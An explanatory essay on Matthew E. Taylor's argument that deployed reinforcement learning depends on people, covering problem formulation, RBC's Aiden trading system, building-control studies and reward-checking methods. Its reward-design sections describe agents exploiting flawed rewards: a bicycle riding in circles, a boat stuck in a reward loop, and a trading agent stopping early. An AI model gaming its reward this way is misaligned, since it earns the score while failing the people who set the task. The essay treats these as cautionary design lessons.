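# Matthew E. Taylor on deploying trustworthy and responsible reinforcement learning agents

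## Taylor's case that reinforcement learning depends on people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The agent, which may be a program or a robot, observes a situation, acts, and learns from the numerical reward it receives. RL agents became famous for beating people at board games and video games, but far fewer run factories or water plants. Matthew E. Taylor, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, has long worked on bringing RL into practical use. He argues that this happens only when people choose the problem, define it, help the agent learn, judge when it is ready, and maintain it once it is in use, and that researchers give this work too little attention.

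Taylor has studied RL since 2003, and his applied interest is in moving new methods from academic labs into companies, according to his University of Alberta staff page, *Matthew Taylor, PhD, AB*. He is a Fellow at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). His Amii profile, *Matthew (Matt) E. Taylor*, lists an adjunct professorship at Washington State University and an earlier post as principal researcher at Borealis AI, the research lab of the Royal Bank of Canada, whose Aiden trading system uses RL.

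### A cleaning robot as an example

Researchers state an RL problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives a standard definition, M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. R is the reward function, which gives the agent a number for what it does. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

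Suppose a robot cleans an office. Its battery is either charged or low (two states), and each hour it can clean or recharge (two actions). Cleaning for an hour on a charged battery earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low. Recharging earns 0. If the robot cleans on a low battery, it has a 50% chance of finishing the hour, which earns 1 and leaves the battery low, and a 50% chance of running out of power in a corridor, which earns −10. If it runs out, someone carries it to the charger and it starts the next hour charged.

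With γ at 0.9, a charged robot that always recharges when low has an expected discounted total of about 5.3. One that never stops cleaning has an expected total of about −24, so a learning agent should learn to recharge. If the designer forgets the penalty and scores a dead robot as 0, constant cleaning is worth about 6.9, and the better policy is to run the battery flat and wait to be picked up. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases, and the only difference is one number set by the designer. If the designer had also left the battery level out of the state, the robot could not have told a charged battery from a low one.

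### The argument of 2023

Taylor (2023) begins *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* with that dependence on the designer. He counts a task as real-world only if the agent makes "impactful decisions in the real world", as a cleaning robot or a stock-trading program does, which excludes simulated games with no outside consequences. He finds relatively few successes by that standard. He argues that RL is fundamentally "human in the loop", meaning that people shape the system, and that agents can learn much faster with help from people or other agents. He also argues that if the research community ignores the human part, it will miss chances for RL to succeed where success would matter.

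Taylor limits his argument to single agents, not teams of agents, and assumes that people with different skills are willing and able to help, even if they make mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't cover a firm whose traders or plant operators have no time for the project.

Taylor then divides an RL project into five phases, and includes a variant of the learning phase in which humans help directly. For each, he marks which of five groups are useful: business people, subject matter experts (those who know the work the agent will do), operations engineers, laypeople, and specialists in machine learning or RL.

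| Phase | What people decide or supply | Useful groups, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Whether the task suits RL and would repay the cost | 2 |
| 2. Formulation | The states, actions and reward | 3 |
| 3. Learning | Existing data, simulator or live system, algorithm, computing budget | 2 |
| 3′. Human-accelerated learning | Demonstrations, feedback, preferences between recorded attempts | 5 |
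| 4. Deployment | Whether the agent is ready to act with real consequences | 4 |
| 5. Maintenance | Retraining, new inputs, changed goals, supervision | 2 |

In the version he published with a London workshop that May, Taylor arranges the same marks by group. The specialists appear in every phase, while laypeople appear only in human-accelerated learning, where they might say which of two attempts looked better. The marks are based on his own judgement rather than a survey, and he calls the categories broad and overlapping. He points out that if every phase needs RL specialists, most companies are stuck, because few employ any. One of his open questions is how to build systems that such companies could maintain.

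The separation of phase 3 from 3′ also distinguishes required work, such as picking an algorithm and deciding whether to build a simulator, from optional help, such as giving demonstrations. Taylor treats human teaching as optional but usually worthwhile, and he had been making that case for years. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Input* (2018), he reported that non-technical people could usefully demonstrate good behaviour, give feedback while the agent ran, or set it a sequence of tasks. In a set of undated slides, *Human and Agent Cooperative Learning*, he puts the advice more bluntly: "We should cheat whenever possible", where cheating means using knowledge that somebody already has.

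### What benchmarks leave out

Most RL research skips the formulation phase because the researcher starts with a finished MDP. A benchmark task, a standard test problem such as an Atari game, comes with a fixed set of actions and a built-in score. A business has to decide which measurements to give the agent, how fine-grained the actions should be and how to express good performance as a number, while keeping the problem small enough to learn from limited experience. Researchers can develop an algorithm that leads the benchmarks without having practised making these decisions.

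Taylor concedes that the skills involved are hard to measure. One could propose rules of thumb, for example about when demonstrations beat feedback, and test them on a set of benchmark tasks. But he doubts that any such set would represent many real tasks, so he also proposes that academics work with companies and write case studies of how RL succeeds or fails there. This seems right, but companies publicise the projects that worked, and a single project can't be compared with the same project run without the subject matter expert.

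Other researchers have since made similar complaints about benchmarks. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) warns that work aimed at performance risks overfitting to academic tests, which makes its methods hard to apply to new problems. His remedy differs from Taylor's. He would keep familiar benchmarks such as the Atari games but use them to understand how agents learn, and he wants researchers to state precisely how each benchmark maps onto the underlying mathematics.

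Adam White, an Alberta colleague of Taylor's, took up the theme in May 2026 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference. Amii's *Upper Bound Diary* (2026) reports that he complained that researchers can tune laboratory methods endlessly until they do very well on one problem, and that such methods generalise less well than they should. He called this "the greatest sin of our field". A researcher can run a simulated agent from start to finish a thousand times to find good settings, but can't do that with a real treatment plant. White also told the audience that real problems would lead to better algorithms, which reverses the usual order of science and application.

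He could point to early-stage work on predicting solar storms and on how lighting affects plant growth, and to more mature work on water treatment. White co-founded RL Core Technologies, whose control system runs in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia, with annual efficiency gains of 10–20%, according to Amii's promotional page *From Research to Reality*. At the same conference, Soumya Ranjan Sahoo of the software company NTWIST described a factory scheduler. The company first trains it on a large collection of successful schedules, then uses RL to adjust when machines break down or workers change shifts. Sahoo said one maker of drill heads cut its lead time from about 56 days to 12. This is a vendor's account of one anonymous client, but the design is close to what Taylor recommends, which is to begin with what people already know and let the agent learn the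 rest.

On an Amii podcast, the researcher Revan MacQueen discussed why real-world challenges can sometimes be easier than simulated ones.

RL is now also used heavily to train language models, which Taylor's 2023 paper does not discuss. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe RL environments as central to how the leading labs train their models, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. Each environment is a task with a way of scoring it, so the labs were ready to pay heavily for formulation.

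### Where "Reward is enough" disagrees

Taylor contrasts his view with that of a well-known DeepMind article, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them by pursuing the single goal of winning. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a capable enough agent in a rich enough environment would acquire general intelligence in the same way.

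Taylor answers that the reward function "must come from somewhere", and that for now it comes from a person. This is true, and Silver and colleagues never deny it. They write that a human in the loop can determine the reward, through a thumbs-up or a survey, and they suggest that occasional human inspection could score their imagined kitchen robot for cleanliness. They also don't claim that an agent can pick its own job or decide that it is ready to start. Taylor grants that agents may one day go out and learn tasks on their own.

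Taylor disagrees with Silver and colleagues about how much knowledge a designer should build into an agent. Silver and colleagues would rely on experience rather than the designer's prior knowledge, and want agents that work across many environments with little or no modification. Taylor would build in whatever the expert knows. The choice depends largely on how much harm a mistake does. In Go, the simulator is perfect and a lost game wastes only computing time. At a plant, each bad decision wastes chemicals or does worse damage, and an agent that starts with no knowledge will make many of them. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need.

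They also differ on how carefully people must design the reward. The DeepMind authors think intelligence could emerge from almost any signal, even +1 for each round pebble collected, because a determined collector would eventually need tools, vehicles and a company. For Taylor, the reward has to produce good results on the measure the business cares about. An agent could pass the first test and still be useless to its owner. So most of the apparent conflict comes from reading a hypothesis about intelligence as engineering advice, which it mostly isn't. McGill University course slides from 2025 call the DeepMind article a thought experiment.

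*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply, raises a different objection, that one number cannot deal adequately with conflicting objectives, and argues that agents should receive a list of rewards instead. Silver and colleagues had noted that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals. Somebody has to decide the trade-offs under either approach, which supports Taylor's case more than the DeepMind article does.

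The argument over experience has continued within Alberta. In a talk presented in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the DeepMind article, describes a shift from systems that learn only from human data to systems that learn from their own interactions.

### Design, learning and operation

"Human in the loop" can mean that people design the system, help it learn, or watch it while it runs. Taylor uses the phrase broadly, which makes these meanings easy to confuse, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

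Taylor wrote in 2023 that automated methods needed significant work before they could easily help produce an MDP better than one a subject matter expert had carefully designed. That claim was nearly beyond dispute then but has since become less secure. In *A-LAMP*, Je-Gal, Yi and Lee (2025) had language models turn a plain description of a task into states, actions and rewards, write the simulator, and train a policy. On an inventory problem, the system got the MDP right in all 20 trials, but only 30% of trials produced a policy that did the job. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a successor system on five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. It wrote a sound MDP in at least nine runs on every task. The resulting policies succeeded in all ten runs at balancing a pole and in nine at reaching for a target, but in only four at making a humanoid walk and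 four at lifting an object.

The general-purpose coding agents in the same comparison did much worse. In nine of ten attempts at the lifting task, Claude Code produced a program that ran, but none of those programs yielded a successful policy. The failures the researchers describe include rewards that did not match the task and minor reward terms that outweighed the main goal.

So a person no longer has to write the MDP, at least for a simulated robot. People still wrote the task descriptions, including what would count as success, and supplied the model of each robot. Those experiments did not test a real-world task in Taylor's sense or address whether a task was worth doing. His point about design still holds, but it now applies to stating the purpose and checking the result rather than to writing the mathematics.

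Whether people should help an agent learn is an empirical question, and the fair test is to train the same agent with and without help. The answer can vary with the task, the teacher and how hard it is to gather experience. Taylor says that ignoring existing knowledge "typically" slows learning, which allows for exceptions such as AlphaZero.

The claim that people must supervise agents in operation also needs its own support. People design thermostats, for example, but don't supervise them while they run. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Taylor co-wrote, call RL a human-in-the-loop paradigm "even when an agent eventually performs its task autonomously". By that definition, an agent counts as human-in-the-loop even if nobody has looked at it for a year. The definition may help remind researchers where rewards come from, but a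 plant manager cannot use it to decide whether to staff the control room at night.

In the 2023 paper, Taylor leaves open what kind of real-time supervision a deployed agent requires, listing it as a question for the maintenance phase. The need for supervision depends on how much harm a wrong action could do in the particular job, whether a person could spot it in time, and how often conditions change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in RL, identifies large changes in the deployment environment as a central challenge because they may force a team to redesign the algorithm and deploy it again. That is a strong reason for periodic review but a weaker one for having a person approve each action, which would sometimes defeat the purpose of using an agent. For example, Amii describes a system that resets the controls on hundreds of gas wells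 every few days, with a precision that it says no human team could match across so many wells. Taylor said on an Amii podcast that he wants a doctor to supervise AI decisions in surgery, where the stakes are different.

Taylor expected some readers to find all this obvious. He replies that the field's research suggests his colleagues either do not recognise these problems or undervalue them, and that they will not study how to make a correct MDP as long as they assume someone will hand them one. This defence rests on what researchers choose to work on and does not claim that his points are surprising. Castro's and White's complaints suggest that he had a point, though White has a company that sells the alternative.

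## Choosing a problem and defining it for the agent

Before a company defines a task for an RL agent, it has to decide whether RL is the right tool. In 2021 Taylor and Kathryn Hume, then interim head of Borealis AI, wrote a guide to this for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*, titled *Why AI That Teaches Itself to Achieve a Goal Is the Next Big Thing*. As Amii's *AI's Self-Teaching Abilities* (2021) summarises it, a manager should:

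1. list what the company is trying to achieve
2. consider other techniques
3. think carefully about the outcome to ask for
4. work out whether RL is worth it
5. prepare to be patient.

Taylor and Hume thought RL suited any business process that involves a sequence of decisions, especially if the process generates dense data and conditions may change in ways nobody could write into rules. The advice to consider other techniques rules out many problems. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can use supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled answers, because it has years of records showing who defaulted. A trader buying a large block of shares in small pieces has no such answers, because nobody knows what the best purchase at 10:42 would have been, and each purchase changes the market for the next one.

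Taylor's undated finance slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, contain a more probing list of questions. He asks how expensive failures would be, including those the agent makes while exploring, and how much the company can expect to improve on the best existing method. He also asks how hard it would be to set up an environment where the agent can get data and act, whether there are side benefits such as marketing, and whether the team could first try an abstract version of the task to see how difficult it is.

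The consequences of failure matter because an agent may need a great many attempts, and the early ones may be close to random. Taylor's example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game Dota 2 by playing 180 years' worth of games every day on 128,000 processor cores. A factory can't supply that much experience, so much depends on whether the task is fully virtual, has an approximate simulator, or has no simulator. With no simulator, the company pays for every experiment, and conditions may change before the agent has learned enough to be useful. Taylor suggests starting from an existing agent or a person's behaviour, and adding a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

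None of these questions has a threshold. Taylor wrote in 2023 that how to identify good RL problems and estimate their return was an open question. A company has to weigh the value of success against the chance that its team will succeed and the time it will take, and he thought this was especially hard for firms without experienced RL staff. Those firms are the least able to answer the checklist's questions, even though they need it most. The most useful item is probably trying an easier version of the problem first, because the company can then run an experiment instead of guessing, although an agent that learns the easier version may still fail at the real one.

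### A mature technology with few deployments

In the 2021 article, Taylor and Hume called RL "a mature technology" that businesses were only starting to apply. Two years later Taylor wrote that there had been relatively few successful deployments in real-world tasks. The two statements are compatible if "mature" refers to the learning algorithms. In 2021 a company could download a well-tested algorithm but still had to supply the states, actions, reward and simulator for its own business. Taylor was also writing for different readers, in 2021 for managers who might never have heard of RL and in 2023 for researchers who he thought were neglecting its practical problems.

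Calling RL "mature" was still generous. The finance slides also call it mature, but they list among its weaknesses heavy computation, possibly very poor early performance, and solutions that are often black boxes. Research on heating and cooling gives some idea of the gap between published methods and working ones. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on RL for building control had reached a real building.

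### Aiden, a system for buying and selling shares

Taylor's main example in the finance slides is Aiden, the Royal Bank of Canada's trading system. He spent two and a half years at Borealis AI, since renamed RBC Borealis. He did not co-write the technical article on Aiden, which has six authors, but RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* lists two papers he co-wrote as related research.

Aiden carries out orders that clients have already decided on. A client might ask the bank to buy a certain number of shares by a certain time, and Aiden has to get a good price. Buying everything at once would push the price up. In the technical article, RBC Borealis gives the example of a market where sellers offer 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. A buyer who orders 1,750 shares and will pay no more than 166.01 gets 750 of them. The other 1,000 have to wait, and the cheapest remaining offer is now higher. A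 broker therefore splits the client's order into smaller ones and spreads them over time, at the risk that the price rises in the meantime.

**State.** Aiden observes several hundred numbers. Some describe the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between the volumes buyers and sellers are offering. Others describe Aiden's own position, including how aggressively it has been trading and how many shares it still has to buy. The developers rescale prices and volumes so that the same system can trade very different stocks. Taylor calls the choice of inputs a core trade secret and says the researchers knew only some of them.

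**Actions.** Aiden picks a level of aggressiveness, from doing nothing or withdrawing an existing order up to buying immediately at the sellers' price, and separate software turns that choice into an order with a specific price and size. This follows Taylor's 2023 advice that too many actions slow learning, too few rule out the best behaviour, and very low-level ones force the agent to learn things that people could have provided. Aiden doesn't have to learn how to write a valid order, or whether to buy or sell, which the client decides. However, it can't discover a tactic that the software doesn't offer.

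**Learning.** A neural network takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. It also carries information forward between steps, because a single snapshot shows only part of what is happening in the market. RBC Borealis trains the network with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. The method stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit. If the old policy chose a successful action 10% of the time and the limit is 1.2, raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain in that update.

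Aiden trains in a simulated market built from historical trading data, where it can practise faster than real time without losing anyone's money. The developers can also have several agents compete in the same simulation. Taylor says that starting in a simulator "worked surprisingly well". He had reason to be surprised, because historical records can't show how other traders would have reacted to orders that Aiden never placed. The simulator therefore has to estimate how Aiden's orders would affect prices, which is the effect Aiden is supposed to limit.

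### Scoring a trade

Aiden's first version used a common benchmark, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). This is the sum of each price times the volume traded at that price, divided by the total volume:

VWAP = Σ(price × volume) / Σ(volume)

Suppose 1,000 shares trade at $10.00 and 3,000 trade at $10.20 while the order is open. The VWAP is (1,000 × $10.00 + 3,000 × $10.20) / 4,000, or $10.15. RBC Borealis bases the reward on the difference between the market's VWAP and the prices Aiden achieved. Nobody knows the VWAP until the period ends, so the agent can't receive this reward until then.

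Suppose a client wants 4,000 shares and the agent buys 1,000 at $10.00, then stops. It has beaten the benchmark by 15 cents a share, but the client is still 3,000 shares short. If the price is $10.40 the next morning, buying the rest brings the client's average to $10.30, well above the benchmark.

An agent rewarded only for its savings would learn to stop early, because that saves $150 against the VWAP, while buying all 4,000 shares at the market's prices saves nothing. Taylor's slides therefore include completing the desired trade in the reward, alongside VWAP. In this example, a penalty of more than 5 cents for each missing share would make finishing the better choice. With a very large penalty, though, the agent might rush to finish at bad prices. Designers have ways to check a reward, but someone still has to decide how much an unfinished order matters.

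VWAP is also a weak benchmark for large orders. If the agent in the example did buy all 4,000 shares, it would match the benchmark exactly, whatever it paid, because its own trades would be the entire market. More generally, an agent that drives up the price also drives up the average it has to beat. The arrival price, which is the market price when the order starts, avoids this problem. If the arrival price were $10.00, buying all 4,000 shares at an average of $10.15 would count as a loss of 15 cents a share.

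In November 2022, RBC Capital Markets (2022) launched Aiden Arrival, which targets that benchmark. It uses more than 300 inputs, compared with about 200 in the VWAP version according to Verdict, and has a wider set of actions. The client's request had hardly changed, but the bank revised the reward, the state and the actions because the definition of a good price was different.

### What is known about Aiden's results

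The bank launched Aiden on October 14, 2020, for clients trading US and Canadian shares. In the announcement (RBC Capital Markets, 2020), the bank's head of equities algorithmic trading said that Aiden had shown it could "significantly reduce slippage" against the market VWAP in US shares. Slippage is the gap between the expected price of a trade and the actual one. He said the bank had used a standardised evaluation to eliminate bias, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the reduction or the number of orders tested. It reports that Aiden performs more than 32 million calculations per order, which is a measure of computation rather than trading performance.

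The bank also called the market turmoil of the COVID-19 pandemic "a great proving ground". In *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform*, Basar (2021) reported that Aiden was still in testing during the worst of the turmoil, in March 2020. Shary Mudassir, an executive at the bank, told Basar that performance had stayed strong and that clients' feedback since the launch had been "stellar".

For a convincing test, RBC would need to assign similar orders at random to Aiden and to its older algorithm, then publish the average slippage of each and how much it varied. RBC may well have run a similar test privately, and a broker has commercial reasons to keep the details to itself. But RBC has published only a claim of success, without a measured result.

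The system has at least lasted. *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, a promotional article by Hilton, one of the bank's executives, announced that the VWAP version was live in the UK and Europe, with Arrival still to follow there. In January 2026 RBC still listed Aiden on its website as an electronic trading platform that uses deep RL. A bank would probably not keep offering clients an algorithm for five years if it traded badly, though this is little evidence of how much better it is than the alternatives.

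RBC now uses the name Aiden for other products, so recent reports need careful reading. Reuters' *Canadian lender RBC sets up new AI team for capital markets unit* (May 2025) called Aiden the bank's first generative AI solution, which doesn't describe the 2020 trading system. Two other reports give figures that don't measure the trading algorithm. NVIDIA's *RBC Capital Markets Advances Research and Banking Capabilities With Agentic AI* reports up to 60% faster report writing and more than 8,000 users for AidenResearch and AidenBanker, which use language models to help analysts and bankers. Retail Banker International also gives the figure of 8,000, for employees using Aiden as an assistant.

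Aiden does well on Taylor's questions. The existing method had a clear weakness: Mudassir said that changes to the old algorithms could take weeks or months and that improvements wore off. The bank could build a simulator, and a bad decision on one small order would usually cost a client little. Aiden also had marketing value. This only weakly supports the checklist, because Taylor presents the checklist in the same slides as Aiden and may have written it with Aiden in mind.

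The advice to be patient looks sound. WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* reports five years of experiments with deep learning and another five years of thinking about what good trading would one day require. Taylor describes a small project started by an early Borealis employee with the lab head's full support. The project then had to win over the capital markets division, which involved "some politics, of course". A company without its own research lab would need to consider whether it could wait that long.

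### A water plant and a heating system

Taylor's slides also cover a water-treatment project in Drayton Valley, Alberta, that involved the University of Alberta, Amii and the company ISL Adapt. The plant treats raw water from the North Saskatchewan River. The state comes from sensors that the project had to add to the filtration plant. The actions include changing the chemicals and washing the filters by running water backwards through them. The reward combines environmental and financial benefits, so somebody has to decide how much money a given environmental benefit is worth, whereas traders already had VWAP as a standard measure.

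Heating and cooling systems show why Taylor asks about early performance. An agent that learns in a real building may need months or years of data, and in the meantime the occupants may be uncomfortable and the bills higher. Aakash Krishna G. S., Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, including Taylor, tried to shorten this period in *Mitigating an adoption barrier of reinforcement learning-based control strategies in buildings* (2023). They trained a large and deliberately varied collection of policies on simulated prototype buildings, then used historical data from a new building to estimate which would work best there. The policies with the best estimates then controlled the new building and continued to learn.

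In three case studies, the chosen policies outperformed the building's default controller by 4.0–30.4% without making occupants less comfortable. They also beat policies that learned only in the new building, by 24.9–74.9% before training there and by 16.2–72.2% after 500 months (more than 41 years) of it. The results strongly support starting with policies learned elsewhere if the company has suitable historical data. But the new buildings were also simulated, so the study did not test moving policies from a simulator to a real building.

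A few other researchers have taken that step. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an agent that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an idealised controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, but used 29% more energy. In a real building, over a two-month cooling season, the agent improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The agent looked better in the real building largely because it was compared with a different controller. A company that wants to know how much RL would improve on its existing controller should therefore test RL against that controller.

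## Specifying rewards and teaching the agent

In his finance slides, Taylor lists as a weakness of RL that an agent "maximizes reward whether it's what you actually wanted or not". His 2023 paper mentions two agents whose learning algorithms worked but whose reward functions were flawed, so they earned high rewards by doing the wrong thing. One was a bicycle that rode in circles, and the other was a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards and never completed its task.

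A designer can easily reward circling by accident. Suppose a bicycle gets 1 point for each metre it moves towards a goal 100 metres away, and loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across earns about 10 points a lap, so the circling bicycle is ahead by the eleventh lap and can keep earning points indefinitely.

Designers add intermediate rewards like these because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it while exploring. According to the slides, such additions can speed up learning but may also let the agent find a high-scoring policy that skips the intended task. A standard remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which for the bicycle could be minus the distance to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ at 1, the bicycle loses as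 much added reward riding away from the goal as it gains riding toward it, so a full lap adds nothing. With γ below 1, the discounted additions over an endless ride sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they can't change which of two rides from the same start scores higher. This kind of shaping can't correct errors in the original reward.

### Checking a reward against people's preferences

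The usual way to check a reward is to train an agent on it and watch what happens. This is slow, and a designer who adjusts the reward after every run may end up with one that suits only a particular algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a paper Taylor co-wrote, propose a check that needs no training, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. A person who knows the task ranks several trajectories from best to worst. The reward function implies a ranking too, because anyone can add up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

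σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The paper's example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes. A safe trip has a total reward of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function ranks the safe trip first, then the gamble, then staying parked, then the crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than take the gamble. Four outcomes make six pairs, and the person's ranking and the reward function's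 agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or 0.67.

If the designer lowers the crash total to −90, the gamble is worth 0 and ties with staying parked, and the coefficient rises to 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −100 the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient reaches 1, so the designer has fixed the reward without training anything. However, the coefficient weights every pair equally. The original reward ranked five of the six pairs correctly, but its one mistake would still send a car out with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so a designer needs to see which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

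### Two small studies

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 RL practitioners on Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated 4 × 4 grid with food and water in its corners. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and chose which of two reward functions matched it better. They did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings.

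With the reward functions alone, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. The paper reports the improvement as 41%, in relative terms. Participants also rated the work as less demanding, by a factor of about 1.5, and 82% preferred having the coefficient. Two participants liked the coefficient alone least of the three options because it gave too little detail, and most favoured the version with the plot.

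Instead of asking a human expert, the researchers ranked the trajectories by the task's own scoring rule, time without hunger, and then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. Participants had the ranking in every condition, so the study does show that the coefficient saves people from difficult mental arithmetic, but it doesn't show what happens when a real expert is inconsistent or forgets to mention something. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead if the stated preferences aren't the person's true ones. The participants' time savings also don't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

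Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test without Taylor, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that has to land between two flags. This time a human expert, one of the researchers, judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of those pairs. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change they made, while the other five saw only each clip's total reward.

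Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the second group (p = 0.042). The second group's average has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. If that is what happened, one more successful participant would have doubled the average. The coefficient probably helped, but the study is too small to show by how much. Having the coefficient also didn't save much labour, since people who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

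The researchers therefore tried having a computer find the weights. The coefficient itself is awkward for this because it changes only when a pair switches order, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, averages this quantity over all the pairs:

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the two trajectories' total rewards, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in total reward. The tanh function keeps every pair's score between −1 and 1, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong, perhaps because the person clicked the wrong button, has little effect on the weights. Such a pair continues to have a large effect under cross-entropy, the standard method.

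On Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC's rewards landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 50% for agents trained on cross-entropy's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward landed successfully 100% of the time. On Hopper, another standard simulated task, agents trained on Soft-TAC's rewards scored about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

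Soft-TAC did best in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where its agents averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, against 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward. But the preferences behind that result came from lap times, not from people judging the driving. The researchers also used preferences to teach a deliberately aggressive style. The learned reward reflected those preferences by almost eliminating the penalty for collisions, and the cars hit each other more often without finishing significantly higher.

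These are all simulations, mostly standard test problems, and the two user studies had 22 participants in total. Taylor's doubts about benchmarks therefore apply to this work too. A more convincing test would be to have a water-plant operator rank a dozen recorded days, for example, and then check whether the coefficient helped engineers choose a reward that made the plant run better.

### Ways to cheat

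A good reward can still be slow to learn from, and this is where Taylor recommends cheating. He gave a talk in December 2020 called *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, subtitled *How to "cheat" and still feel good about it*, about using existing data and the knowledge of imperfect human teachers. His later slides cover several kinds of help:

- **Demonstrations.** Someone does the task and the agent learns from the record. The teacher has to be able to do the job, as a pilot can fly a plane.
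- **Feedback.** Someone tells the agent whether it is doing well or badly. Taylor thinks a layperson can often do this.
- **Preferences.** Someone says which of two trajectories was better, which a layperson can also do.
- **Action advice.** Someone tells the agent what to do in a particular situation. This usually takes a subject matter expert or an agent that has already learned the task.
- **Existing agents.** A trained agent can pass on its data or its policy, or give advice. A company may already have one from a similar site, as in the building study that Taylor co-wrote.

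In Taylor's scheme, an agent can learn from demonstrations, feedback or preferences without a reward signal, while action advice supplements an existing reward. This distinction matters to a company that can't quantify its goal. In their survey, Retzlaff and colleagues consider human help particularly useful where the reward is difficult or impossible to define.

Feedback is easy to give but hard to interpret. In his slides, Taylor questions whether it makes sense to take the obvious approach of treating "good dog" as a reward of +1. He describes an experiment in which an agent's behaviour improved, stayed the same or got worse before people responded to its final attempt. Their responses suggested that people can judge an attempt partly by comparing it with earlier ones.

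Researchers can express this with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from state s onward. Suppose Q is 5 for an action and V is 4. The advantage is +1, and the trainer praises the action. Once the agent has improved enough that V is 6, the same action, with Q still at 5, has an advantage of −1, and the trainer criticizes it. An agent that treated this feedback as a reward would learn as if the task had changed, even though the task was the same and its policy had improved.

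Taylor also worries that researchers are losing interest in this kind of exchange. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that enthusiasm for training robots in isolation on huge recorded datasets overshadows work on teaching them interactively.

### How much live teaching robots need

Live correction is especially labor-intensive because a skilled person has to watch the robot throughout its training. In the HIL-SERL system, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot learns from the correction. Researchers have recently tried several ways of reducing this work.

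Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, keep the operator but select which recorded steps the robot learns from. Their software estimates how much each step would change the randomness of the robot's policy. It discards steps with almost no effect and steps with a very large effect, which can make the robot settle on a habit too early. Most of the discarded steps came from human corrections, but corrections had the strongest influence on early learning. The operators' help was therefore valuable but uneven.

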